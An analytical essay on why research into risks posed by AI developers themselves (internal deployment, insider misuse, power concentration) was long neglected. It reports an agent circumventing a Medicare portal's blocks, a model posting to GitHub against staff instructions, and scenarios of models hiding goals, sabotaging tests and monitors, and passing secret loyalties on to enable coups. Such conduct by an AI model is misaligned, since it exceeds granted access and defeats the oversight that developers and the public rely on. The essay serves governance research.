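# Research on the risks that AI developers themselves pose, and why so little of it was done

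## Three risks from developers, and the idea of undone science

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Discussions of misuse usually concern their customers, such as someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack or a poison, which the developer tries to prevent. But harm can also begin inside the company. Three such risks are easiest to tell apart by who acts. The risk of unsupervised internal deployment is that a model the company runs for its own purposes does damage nobody asked for. The risk of insider misuse is that a member of staff uses a model for a harmful or unauthorised purpose. The risk of power concentration is that the company's leaders use their models to gain durable control over other people that courts, elections, markets and rivals cannot check.

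### The model, the employee and the leadership

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets access. This stage can last months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, noted that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. The model that staff use may also differ from the one customers later get. Developers do some of their research with helpful-only models, which comply with every request because they lack the training and filters that make the public product refuse harmful ones. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's copy has, such as permission to change the code that trains its successor. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of how often developers grant such permissions.

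*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported a case in which the model did the harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) was gathering figures on Australian health spending. When a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access, the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* adds that the agent read non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. Both the government and OpenAI say there is no evidence that it reached patient records. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

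That run was technically an internal evaluation rather than everyday use, but the two differ little once a model under test can reach the live internet. OpenAI provided a clearer example when it paused the internal deployment of an experimental model. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, the model had, among other things, posted to public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after staff had told it to work only through the messaging service Slack.

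In insider misuse, a model follows the instructions of someone who is abusing their privileged access to it. That person could be anyone from a junior employee to the chief executive. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked it about baseball or video games. By xAI's own account, reported by Newsday (2025), an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, breaching company policy and bypassing the usual code review.

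There has been no comparable incident of power concentration, but there are scenarios, including those in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that uses AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need. In one scenario, a chief executive replaces the staff with AI systems that obey only the executive, and orders those systems to give the next generation of AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person. That generation designs the one after it and passes the loyalty on without any other human having to know. Eventually an army deploys systems built by these models, and those systems carry out a coup. There is experimental evidence for one step, since researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought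 relies on argument for the other steps, and says the danger depends on AI much more capable than that of 2025.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. In February 2025, three months before the South Africa episode, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's messages. It told the model to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. This was a form of insider misuse, but it also shielded the company's owner from criticism on a public service, which is a very small example of what people fear from power concentration. It stayed small because xAI let users read its prompts and removed the line once they complained. Users could not have found the same preference by reading the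 prompt if someone had trained it into the model instead.

The three risks overlap in other ways. A rogue employee would want the same helpful-only model that researchers keep for legitimate experiments. The executive in the coup scenario commits insider misuse on the day of the order, and concentrates power only later, if the plan works. A coup leader might also misjudge the AI's loyalty. Forethought considers systems that only seem loyal, help with the coup and then seize power themselves. Keeping the three risks separate is still useful because their remedies differ. Tighter limits on an agent's access might have stopped the Medicare breach, but they would do little about a chief executive with the authority to lift them.

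### What the developer knows, pays for and stands to lose

Developers have fairly good reasons to want research on how customers misuse their models. Safer products are more useful to buyers and better for the company's reputation, and the usual remedies, such as adding a filter or closing an account, mostly restrict the customer. Stix and colleagues point out that these incentives are weaker for a model that only the developer's staff use.

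The developer also holds the evidence, because the records of what an internal model did, and on whose instructions, are on the company's own servers. The Medicare breach happened in June. OpenAI learned of it in August, during a review of its agents' activity that it had begun partly because of another incident, and the Australian government heard on 10 September. The government's own systems had not detected anything. One can read this in OpenAI's favour, since the company reviewed the activity and reported what it found. But in July, an outside researcher would have had no records to study and no way of knowing that the breach had happened.

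OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for a good deal of the research on the safety of frontier models through their own teams, and outside researchers often need the companies' cooperation to examine a model closely. A topic can be neglected even if no company forbids it, because people who work on what their employer needs next will get to some questions late.

Finally, an unwelcome finding would hurt the developer itself. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and wide permissions make it more useful, so if a study concluded that internal models need tighter limits, adopting them would slow the company's own engineers. The limits would most affect automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. Stix and colleagues think this use of models could become far more valuable than selling access to them.

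This conflict of interest is stronger for some risks than for others. A developer has good reason to study the employee who might steal its models. Stix and colleagues record that by April 2025, 20 companies had signed commitments that include safeguards against insiders who threaten unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For internal deployment, the incentives are mixed. A model that breaks out of its limits embarrasses the company and may expose it to legal trouble, but the limits also slow the company down. The conflict is worst when the possible wrongdoer is the chief executive, who has authority over the staff who would do the research.

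### Research that nobody forbids

"Undone science" is a sociological term for areas of research that lack funding, stay incomplete or get little attention, although social movements or civil society groups say they deserve more. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), which defines the term this way, credits the idea to David Hess, a co-author, who had written in 2007 about missing knowledge that a movement could have used against an industrial or political elite. Hess's later book, also titled *Undone Science*, ties the concept to campaigns that try to change whole industries.

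The causal claim behind the term is that research is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so the knowledge that gets produced tends to rest on elites' assumptions and serve their interests. Frickel and colleagues write that "it is only a tendency". Funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, scientists have some independence, and some projects need no grant.

Frickel and colleagues borrow the sociologist Gross's distinction between nonknowledge, known gaps that people think are worth filling, and negative knowledge, which people regard as dangerous or not worth having. The same missing study can be nonknowledge to a campaigner and negative knowledge to the industry concerned or to other scientists.

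Their case of air pollution near oil refineries shows how a question can go unstudied without anyone forbidding it. Gwen Ottinger, a co-author, spent two years as a technical volunteer with groups in California and Louisiana that helped people living beside refineries and chemical plants. These residents suspected that the fumes made them ill, and they worried most about the times when a plant burned off gas or had an accident. To sample the air at those times, they used "buckets", cheap devices that collect an air sample over a few minutes.

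Regulators, by contrast, wanted a broad picture of air quality, so they collected air in steel canisters over 24 hours, every sixth day. Louisiana wrote its limits for individual chemicals as averages over eight hours or a year. For example, suppose a flare holds a chemical at 29 times an eight-hour limit for ten minutes, and the air is otherwise clean. The eight-hour average is 29 × 10 / 480, or about 0.6 of the limit, so the plant complies. If the flare happens on one of the five days in six without a sample, the canisters don't capture it at all.

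In 2001, activists announced that a bucket sample taken near the Orion refinery in New Sarpy contained benzene at 29 times the legal limit. Officials rejected this kind of comparison, with some justification under their own rules, because the sample covered minutes and the limit applied to an average over hours. The residents' data still had some standing, since laboratories analysed bucket samples and longer samples by the same federal method. After residents of Norco documented high concentrations, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there in 2002, but it was also built around long-term averages. The residents' actual question, whether short peaks damage health, remained unanswered. Nobody had banned research on it, but the standard did not treat measurements of peaks as relevant.

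There is a parallel with AI, though it is only a parallel. Developers schedule pre-deployment testing, the safety evaluation they do before releasing a model to outside users, around the release. Staff could use a model for six months before it passes every such test, and the results need not include anything about that use.

### Telling avoidance from absence

Research on one of the developer risks can reasonably be called undone science in Hess's sense if there are few papers and little money relative to the stakes, people outside the companies want the work done, and the gap is linked to somebody's interests. Each of these conditions is harder to establish than it sounds.

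Most of the disagreement about scarcity will be over the phrase "relative to the stakes". Ten papers may be plenty for a remote possibility and far too few for a likely disaster. For power concentration, the stakes are control of a state, but the probability depends on forecasts of AI that did not exist when Forethought wrote. Two readers who accept the same count of papers can therefore reasonably disagree about whether it is low. A shortage is also weaker evidence of neglect in a year when hardly anyone had reason to expect such systems than it is once developers' own leaders were predicting them.

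Demand can also understate what research is missing, because outsiders do not always ask for it. Sahra Gibbon, another of the 2010 co-authors, studied a large British breast cancer charity through more than 45 interviews and several focus groups. She found supporters who raised money energetically but thought it improper to tell scientists what to study. Research on environmental causes of the disease remained marginal, and only a minority of activists complained. A lack of public complaint is therefore poor evidence that no research is missing, particularly where the likely critics depend on the institution they would have to criticise.

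Even if there are few papers on a subject and loud demand for them, that does not show that anybody's interests caused the gap, because several other causes can produce the same pattern. In the standard example, medical research neglected rare diseases for a long time, and patients' associations had to campaign for attention. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, an article on civil society and technology, observes that research often goes undone because it is unprofitable or costs too much, and that may be the whole explanation for rare diseases. A drug company that ignores a rare disease is following its commercial interest in a loose sense, but it is not avoiding an answer that would hurt it, which is what AI developers are accused of doing.

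Some research cannot be done at all. Critics of the chlorine industry argued that no programme could systematically test the many thousands of chlorinated chemicals one at a time, and Frickel and colleagues call this undoable science. Scientists may also avoid a subject because it is taboo. Joanna Kempner and her co-workers interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities about work they would not do. Alcohol researchers among them wanted to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, but felt they could not because the public believed so strongly that treatment means lifelong abstinence. This pressure came from lay groups, not an industry. Scientists may also dismiss a question because their own theories suggest it is not worth the trouble. *Undone science and social movements*, a review of the field, notes that when funding fashions change and money moves from old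 areas to new ones, the boundary between the known and the unknown shifts too.

To distinguish avoidance from these other causes, researchers would need evidence that the other causes do not predict. The most direct evidence would be documents showing that a company shelved a study because of what it might find, or refused data to researchers who asked an awkward question while granting it to others. If questions that are just as difficult and alarming, but harmless to the developers, attracted researchers years earlier, that would also make cost and difficulty less plausible as the whole explanation. *Symposium*, an overview of ignorance in reproductive biomedicine, describes another sign, which is a gap in research on products whose safety is supported by a much larger body of industry-funded research. For AI, that sign is weak by itself, since any company has ordinary commercial reasons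 to test what it sells.

The comparison has to be made separately for each risk. Secrecy could explain much of any shortage of research on internal deployment, because the companies hold the necessary facts. It explains much less of any shortage of research on power concentration, because a researcher can use published sources to set out how a coup might work and needs no permission to begin.

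## Before 2025: warnings without a research programme

OpenAI's founders were worried about power concentration before they started the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies to it. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes an email from a year later, in which Musk complained about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

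### The founders' emails, the Charter and the Windfall Clause

By 2017 two of Musk's cofounders had the same fear about him. The founders had agreed that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted to be that company's chief executive and majority owner. OpenAI (2024) published his proposal for the board in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He would have the right to appoint four directors and would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter once the board grew to sixteen people.

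On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk, objecting that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work). They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final system. They did not accuse him of lying, but argued that nobody should build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he later chose to. They also rejected his suggestion that their greatest power was their ability to leave, because a company on its way to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. This is quite close to the reasoning in Forethought's coup scenarios, where a leader no longer depends on people who might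 refuse.

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had hesitated to raise any of this because they were afraid of losing them as partners. They admitted that they had been ready to sweep questions about long-term control "under the rug". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying.

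OpenAI chose and partly redacted these emails while fighting Musk in court, so the selection probably makes the company look better. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quoted the central passage from emails revealed in the court case, so that passage is not in doubt. The emails are good evidence that leaders of a frontier developer understood the risk in 2017. But they stayed private until 2024, so outside researchers could not have built on them before then.

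The public version of the worry was a single sentence in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter does not define "unduly" or provide a test or procedure for deciding whether OpenAI itself has broken the promise. OpenAI also wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, which would leave outsiders with less to study, although it promised to share more research on safety and policy. The sentence has stayed in the Charter through several changes in the company's structure. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires OpenAI's new for-profit corporation to publish the Charter.

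*The Windfall Clause*, a short paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), set out a more developed proposal, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company with profits worth 2% of world product would owe 0.209% of world product, or about a tenth of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing.

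The short paper's four reasons for the clause were lost jobs, inequality, social stability and better norms among developers. Political power was not among them, but in the full report O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) warned that immense wealth could bring political power and give the shareholders of AI companies disproportionate influence over society, perhaps for a long time. The clause only redistributes money, so a company could pay everything it owed and still decide whom its models obeyed. One critic, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, thought the clause might make things worse, because it would mainly benefit the companies' managers and leave them with more effective power than ordinary corporate governance would. A commenter pointed out that the report's designs would pay the money into a trust outside the developer's control. The critic replied that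 the objection was to how attempts to implement the clause looked in practice.

OpenAI was one of the funders of the Windfall Clause report, and its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, was by then working at OpenAI as a policy researcher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*. This counts against the claim that developers simply avoided the subject, since one of them helped pay for research on the concentration of its own future wealth. The topic was fairly comfortable for developers, though, because the clause would cost a company nothing unless it became one of the most profitable in history, and O'Keefe and colleagues presented it to firms as a way to win goodwill and reduce the risk of hostile regulation.

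### Safety policies built around release

In November 2015, Altman planned bylaws that would require OpenAI's board to consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Eight years later, the large developers began to publish much more detailed policies, but most of the limits still applied to release.

These policies use capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, describes how good a model would have to be at it to cause serious concern, and commits to having certain safeguards ready by the time a model reaches that level. If the safeguards are not ready, it promises to delay or stop. This lets a company agree to a rule before it knows when, or whether, a model will trigger it.

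OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category, before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, but it could keep developing a model that scored high. A footnote defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact".

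That definition matters a good deal for internal use. OpenAI would give a high score to a model that could find valuable flaws in well-defended software and write working attacks on them without human help. Unless safeguards lowered the score, OpenAI could not release the model, but it could keep improving it, and the limit on deployment would not stop its own staff from using it. OpenAI promised tighter security to prevent theft of such a model. Only a critical score would halt development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 revision, kept a similar division, with safeguards required before deployment at the high level and also during development at the critical level.

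OpenAI knew what a model could do before release. Its critical level for autonomy included a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems or conduct AI research without people, which OpenAI thought could set off a runaway process of self-improvement. It described a model at the critical level for persuasion as a powerful weapon for "controlling nation-states". But these definitions were based on the model's ability and did not distinguish between use by a stranger and use by the company's own chief executive.

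The earliest of the policies, version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), is also the clearest exception to the pattern. It listed misuse by "internal users (compromised or malicious)" among the risks to manage, and its example of another risk was a model escaping during internal use. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. From ASL-3 upwards, Anthropic promised to log all model inputs and outputs during internal use, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use or for attempts by the model to act in the outside world. The policy covered both insider misuse and unsupervised internal deployment more than a year before either had dedicated reports.

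Anthropic planned to test its models without waiting for a release. It would test a model each time its effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold, and also every three months. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the threshold in one test would therefore be tested again before it became dangerous. One sample task was to retrain an open model so that it behaved normally except when someone asked for its birthday, when it would insult the user. This behaviour resembles a secret loyalty, though it is harmless. Anthropic included the task to find out whether an AI could do such work alone, not because an employee might order it.

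Anthropic's policy still had large gaps. Anthropic classed its best model of the time, Claude 2, as ASL-2, so its promise to log internal use was not yet in force. At ASL-2 it promised to limit access to the model weights and to set up a programme to detect insider threats. The policy treated internal users as people who might act against the company and the leadership as the people who would respond, with the chief executive among those who would discuss deleting a model that had become too dangerous. Changes to the policy did need the board's approval, after consultation with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Although Anthropic called broader societal processes in which AI plays an indirect role important, a footnote excluded them from the policy, and this would exclude most forms of power concentration.

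Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It combined security measures against theft of the weights with deployment measures against misuse. It also scheduled a new round of tests at each sixfold increase in computing power, while the governance part of OpenAI's framework called for tests at each twofold increase. The companies therefore planned to test models during development as well as just before release. Outside Anthropic's policy, however, most of the safeguards triggered by a worrying result addressed theft or use by the public. The evaluation organisation METR criticised this focus in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

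This design was reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic did not believe that merely possessing the models of the time posed a significant risk. It was probably right. A chatbot that makes frequent mistakes and has no access to a company's systems does little damage while only engineers use it, but releasing it to millions of people can cause many kinds of harm. This reasoning became weaker as developers gave their models more to do in-house, but nothing automatically prompted a company that had written its rules around release to revisit them.

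### The price of inconvenient speech

Between 2020 and 2024, several people with inside knowledge of an AI developer clashed with it over what they had written or wanted to say. In each case, the company disputed at least part of the story.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discussed the energy large language models use, the prejudices they absorb from web text and how easily their fluent output misleads readers. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She set out conditions for doing so and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

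Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues who protested said that Google often approved papers at equally short notice. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later apologised for the doubts that her departure had raised among staff, but did not concede that the company had been wrong about the paper. The missing citations may have been a real weakness, but peer review normally deals with such weaknesses.

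Helen Toner's dispute with OpenAI was unusual because she sat on its board. In October 2023, as a researcher at Georgetown University, she published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It examined how companies and governments can make their promises believable by accepting some loss. It contrasted Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude, with OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to Toner that the paper could hurt OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company, and told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

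On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that disagreement about safety and the speed of commercialisation was central. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later said that after the paper came out, Altman had misled other directors to try to remove her. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This sequence does not establish that Toner lost her seat because of the paper, since she had also just voted to remove the chief executive.

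OpenAI's exit agreements affected many more people. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

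Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should not have been in any document, that he had not known about it and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the relevant powers. This made his account harder to accept, though it does not prove he had read the clauses. Within days OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual. The terms had bound people who had seen how the company used its models before release and could have told researchers about it. Because they covered criticism of every kind, they are not evidence that OpenAI wanted to suppress any particular line of research.

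In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies hold much private information about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity and many of the risks came from activity that was legal. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous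 debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff.

None of these people got into trouble for studying internal deployment, insider misuse or power concentration. Gebru's paper was about the effects of a product, and Toner's was about the credibility of promises. The letter comes closest to the three risks, since its signatories wanted a safe way to pass on what only insiders could know. Determining how far such episodes discouraged others from studying the developers would require evidence about the people who stayed silent.

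### What existed by the end of 2024

Each of the three risks had been the subject of at least one serious piece of research before 2025.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), from the University of Oxford, listed "robust totalitarianism" among the most extreme dangers of AI. Dafoe wrote that surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to elites and especially to leaders. The agenda was a list of questions for others to research, and it was mainly about governments rather than the heads of AI companies. By 2024 there was also some funding for work on AI and power concentration, as the Future of Life Institute had invited grant applications on the topic.

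The strongest counterexample on internal deployment, a threat model tested with experiments, came from a developer. In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (October 2024), Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model could undermine the organisation building or using it. The tests covered steering people towards bad decisions, slipping errors into code, hiding abilities from evaluators and weakening the monitoring of other models. The researchers concluded that light safeguards were enough for the models of the time. Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, funded and published the research.

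Work on insiders concentrated on theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report from the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues, catalogued 38 ways to steal a model, several of which need an employee's help. It mostly did not cover employees who have permission to use a model and do something harmful with it without copying it.

There were also policy proposals. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023 and added a separate checklist for frontier models in closed deployment in 2024. The checklist is described as covering only models that a company builds into its products without releasing them, which leaves out other things staff might do with a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about the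 training of very large models and the results of their safety tests, whether or not they planned a release.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to assess whether one of the largest models could cause critical harm before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. This requirement would have covered most internal uses. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. The state legislature passed it in August 2024. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal, while Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that rules based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were dangerous.

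This work did not amount to a research programme. Nobody had followed up Dafoe's questions about leaders with a detailed public account of how someone in charge of a frontier developer might seize power, or of what would stop them. Nobody had published a comparable analysis of what an authorised employee could do with a helpful-only model. The sabotage tests showed what a model could do in an artificial setting, but there were no figures on how widely developers used unreleased models, with what permissions, or how often something went wrong. The AI Incident Database had been collecting cases since 2020, but mostly from press reports, and journalists rarely hear about a model that misbehaves on a company's own servers.

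## Early 2025: internal deployment becomes a research subject

On 17 January 2025, METR published a post criticising pre-deployment testing. It cited METR's own past evaluations as examples of the approach, along with those of Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute. Three months later, Apollo published a long report on internal deployment, and a Washington think tank followed with one about security.

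### Why a test at release comes too late

METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger even people who never use it, and can do so before its developer releases it. Ordinary products mainly endanger their customers, so testing them before sale is early enough. Carmakers crash-test cars, toy makers check for choking hazards, and medical device makers run clinical trials. Testing AI before deployment also makes sense if most of the harm comes from malicious users or mass adoption. METR accepted that pre-deployment tests prevent a lot of such harm and wanted developers to keep doing them.

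A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them. METR explains in a footnote that this risk is harder to reverse than the others. A company can end the dangers of public or internal use by stopping that use, but a thief can still take the weights of an unused model for as long as the company keeps them.

METR thought that employees with access to a model might misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. It added that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use incredibly powerful systems. This objection applies even if the employees mean well.

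The model itself could begin acting harmfully even earlier, during training. An AI agent with goals its developer did not intend might sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or recruit human supporters through persuasion or coercion.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, gives it to staff in February and tests it in July, just before release. A spy could have stolen it any time from January, and an engineer could have misused it any time from February. If the model fails the July test, the company can keep it from the public, but it will already have run the other risks for months.

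METR slightly overstated its case when it wrote that such testing does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. A bad result in July could lead the company to search its records from the spring, or to change how it trains the next model. METR's description also fits some developers better than others, since Anthropic's 2023 policy had already tied tests to computing power and the calendar rather than to release. Still, tests cannot prevent harm that happens before they are run.

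METR proposed that developers put more effort into three other kinds of policy, which it called much more neglected. First, developers should forecast what a model will be able to do, avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle, and at the very least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Second, they should secure the weights of today's model before developing a stronger one, and monitor how staff and AI agents use it. Third, they should tell the public how they decide to train larger models and how they manage the risks of models that nobody outside the company has seen. They should also protect whistleblowers much more strongly, to give outsiders some assurance that the company is following its own policies.

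An obvious objection to the last proposal is that disclosure could show rivals which methods work and foreign intelligence services what is worth stealing. METR conceded that transparency sometimes weakens security, and that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection. But it replied that a company can publish its rules without publishing the details of its models. It compared this to how security researchers responsibly report a newly discovered software flaw without immediately making it public.

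*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates public documents from private reports to regulators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 guide for developers by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, does the same. It suggests that a company send its indicators of insider threat to regulators in confidence and leave them out of the public summary.

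A confidential report to a regulator answers most of the secrecy objection, provided that the regulator is competent and can keep secrets. It doesn't fully answer METR's concern about the public. METR's example was an image generator without the usual restrictions, which can make photorealistic pictures of any scene. People can be suitably suspicious of images if they know that such a tool exists, but a confidential report wouldn't tell them.

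### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues published *AI Behind Closed Doors* on 17 April 2025, and Apollo described it as the first report of its kind. While METR had made its case in a short blog post, Apollo's report attempted a definition and included two detailed scenarios, comparisons with other industries, a review of existing law and recommendations.

It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the phrase, which also covers a company's engineers using models that the public can buy. The word "exclusively" limits the definition to the period when outsiders have no experience of a system. That period lasted six months for GPT-4 and more than a year for Voice Engine, an OpenAI tool that imitates a person's voice from a short recording.

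But even after a model is released, the company's own copy can have different filters and permissions from the one customers use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also lists as a difference the higher-stakes work that staff give the internal copy. The narrow definition would miss an unfiltered internal copy if that copy and the public version are considered the same system.

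Stix and colleagues were most worried about developers using their models to automate AI research. In their first scenario, a company gives this work to a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model writes code, runs experiments and helps to train its successor. As it gets faster, people check less of its work, because checking everything would cancel much of the benefit. If the model conceals its goals, it can protect them by weakening the tests that might expose it, using the company's computers for its own purposes, and passing its goals on to the next model. That model does the same job with greater ability, and at some point the company can no longer correct the process.

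A misaligned model in a developer's research department is worse than one in a customer's hands, mainly because it can influence the models developed after it. A customer's copy may give harmful advice, but one undetected fault in the research department's model could affect every later generation.

Someone who works at a developer might reply that internal use is bounded and supervised, since the company knows its users, owns the machines and can switch everything off. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a version of this view in which companies would write a small amount of carefully locked-down infrastructure and let the AIs act only through it. The post disputes that this would work, and a commenter agrees. If a company expects its models to carry out engineering projects from beginning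 to end, they will need roughly the access an employee has. Wherever they lack it, a person has to step in and becomes a bottleneck.

*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* also argues that ordinary company security is a poor guide to managing internal AI. Security teams can give employees broad access because there are not many of them and most are trustworthy. Outside attackers are far more numerous, but they can be given almost no access. The post argues that internal AI combines the harder part of each problem, because the models need an insider's access and could outnumber the defenders. The company does have some advantages over its AIs that it lacks over human spies, such as being able to test the same model thousands of times and read what it writes while it works. The post therefore argues that research on using untrusted models safely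 is still worthwhile.

Events in 2026 partly supported each side. Before Anthropic let its staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour to make sure that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published safety assessment of the model, says this was the first time it had arranged such a review. The review was very close to what METR had asked for thirteen months earlier, and it shows that a developer can supervise the start of internal use with a delay of one day. The model passed, but Anthropic also reports that early internal versions took a few problematic actions, and that it found problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally. A one-day review can therefore support monitoring but not replace it.

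In the second scenario, which can happen even if the models are obedient, a company automates its research, improves its systems much faster than outsiders realise, and uses them to gain economic and political power that nobody can check. Apollo calls this power "unconstrained and undetected", and it is unconstrained because it is undetected. Competitors can copy a product they have seen, legislators can respond to one that worries voters, and customers can complain. Kwon and Casper note that companies often improve a system once its problems become visible to the public. But outsiders can't react to a system they don't know about, even if it is the company's most important one. Forethought's scenarios of an AI-enabled coup, which appeared the same month, extend this reasoning to the seizure of a state.

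The plausibility of the second scenario depends largely on two questions. One is whether a company could hide such rapid progress. It would be hard to conceal the enormous data centres and electricity use required, but outsiders could not tell from these how well the models work. The other is whether automated AI research would speed up progress enough for the company to leave everyone else behind. It might not, because experiments take time and computing power however quickly a model can think of them.

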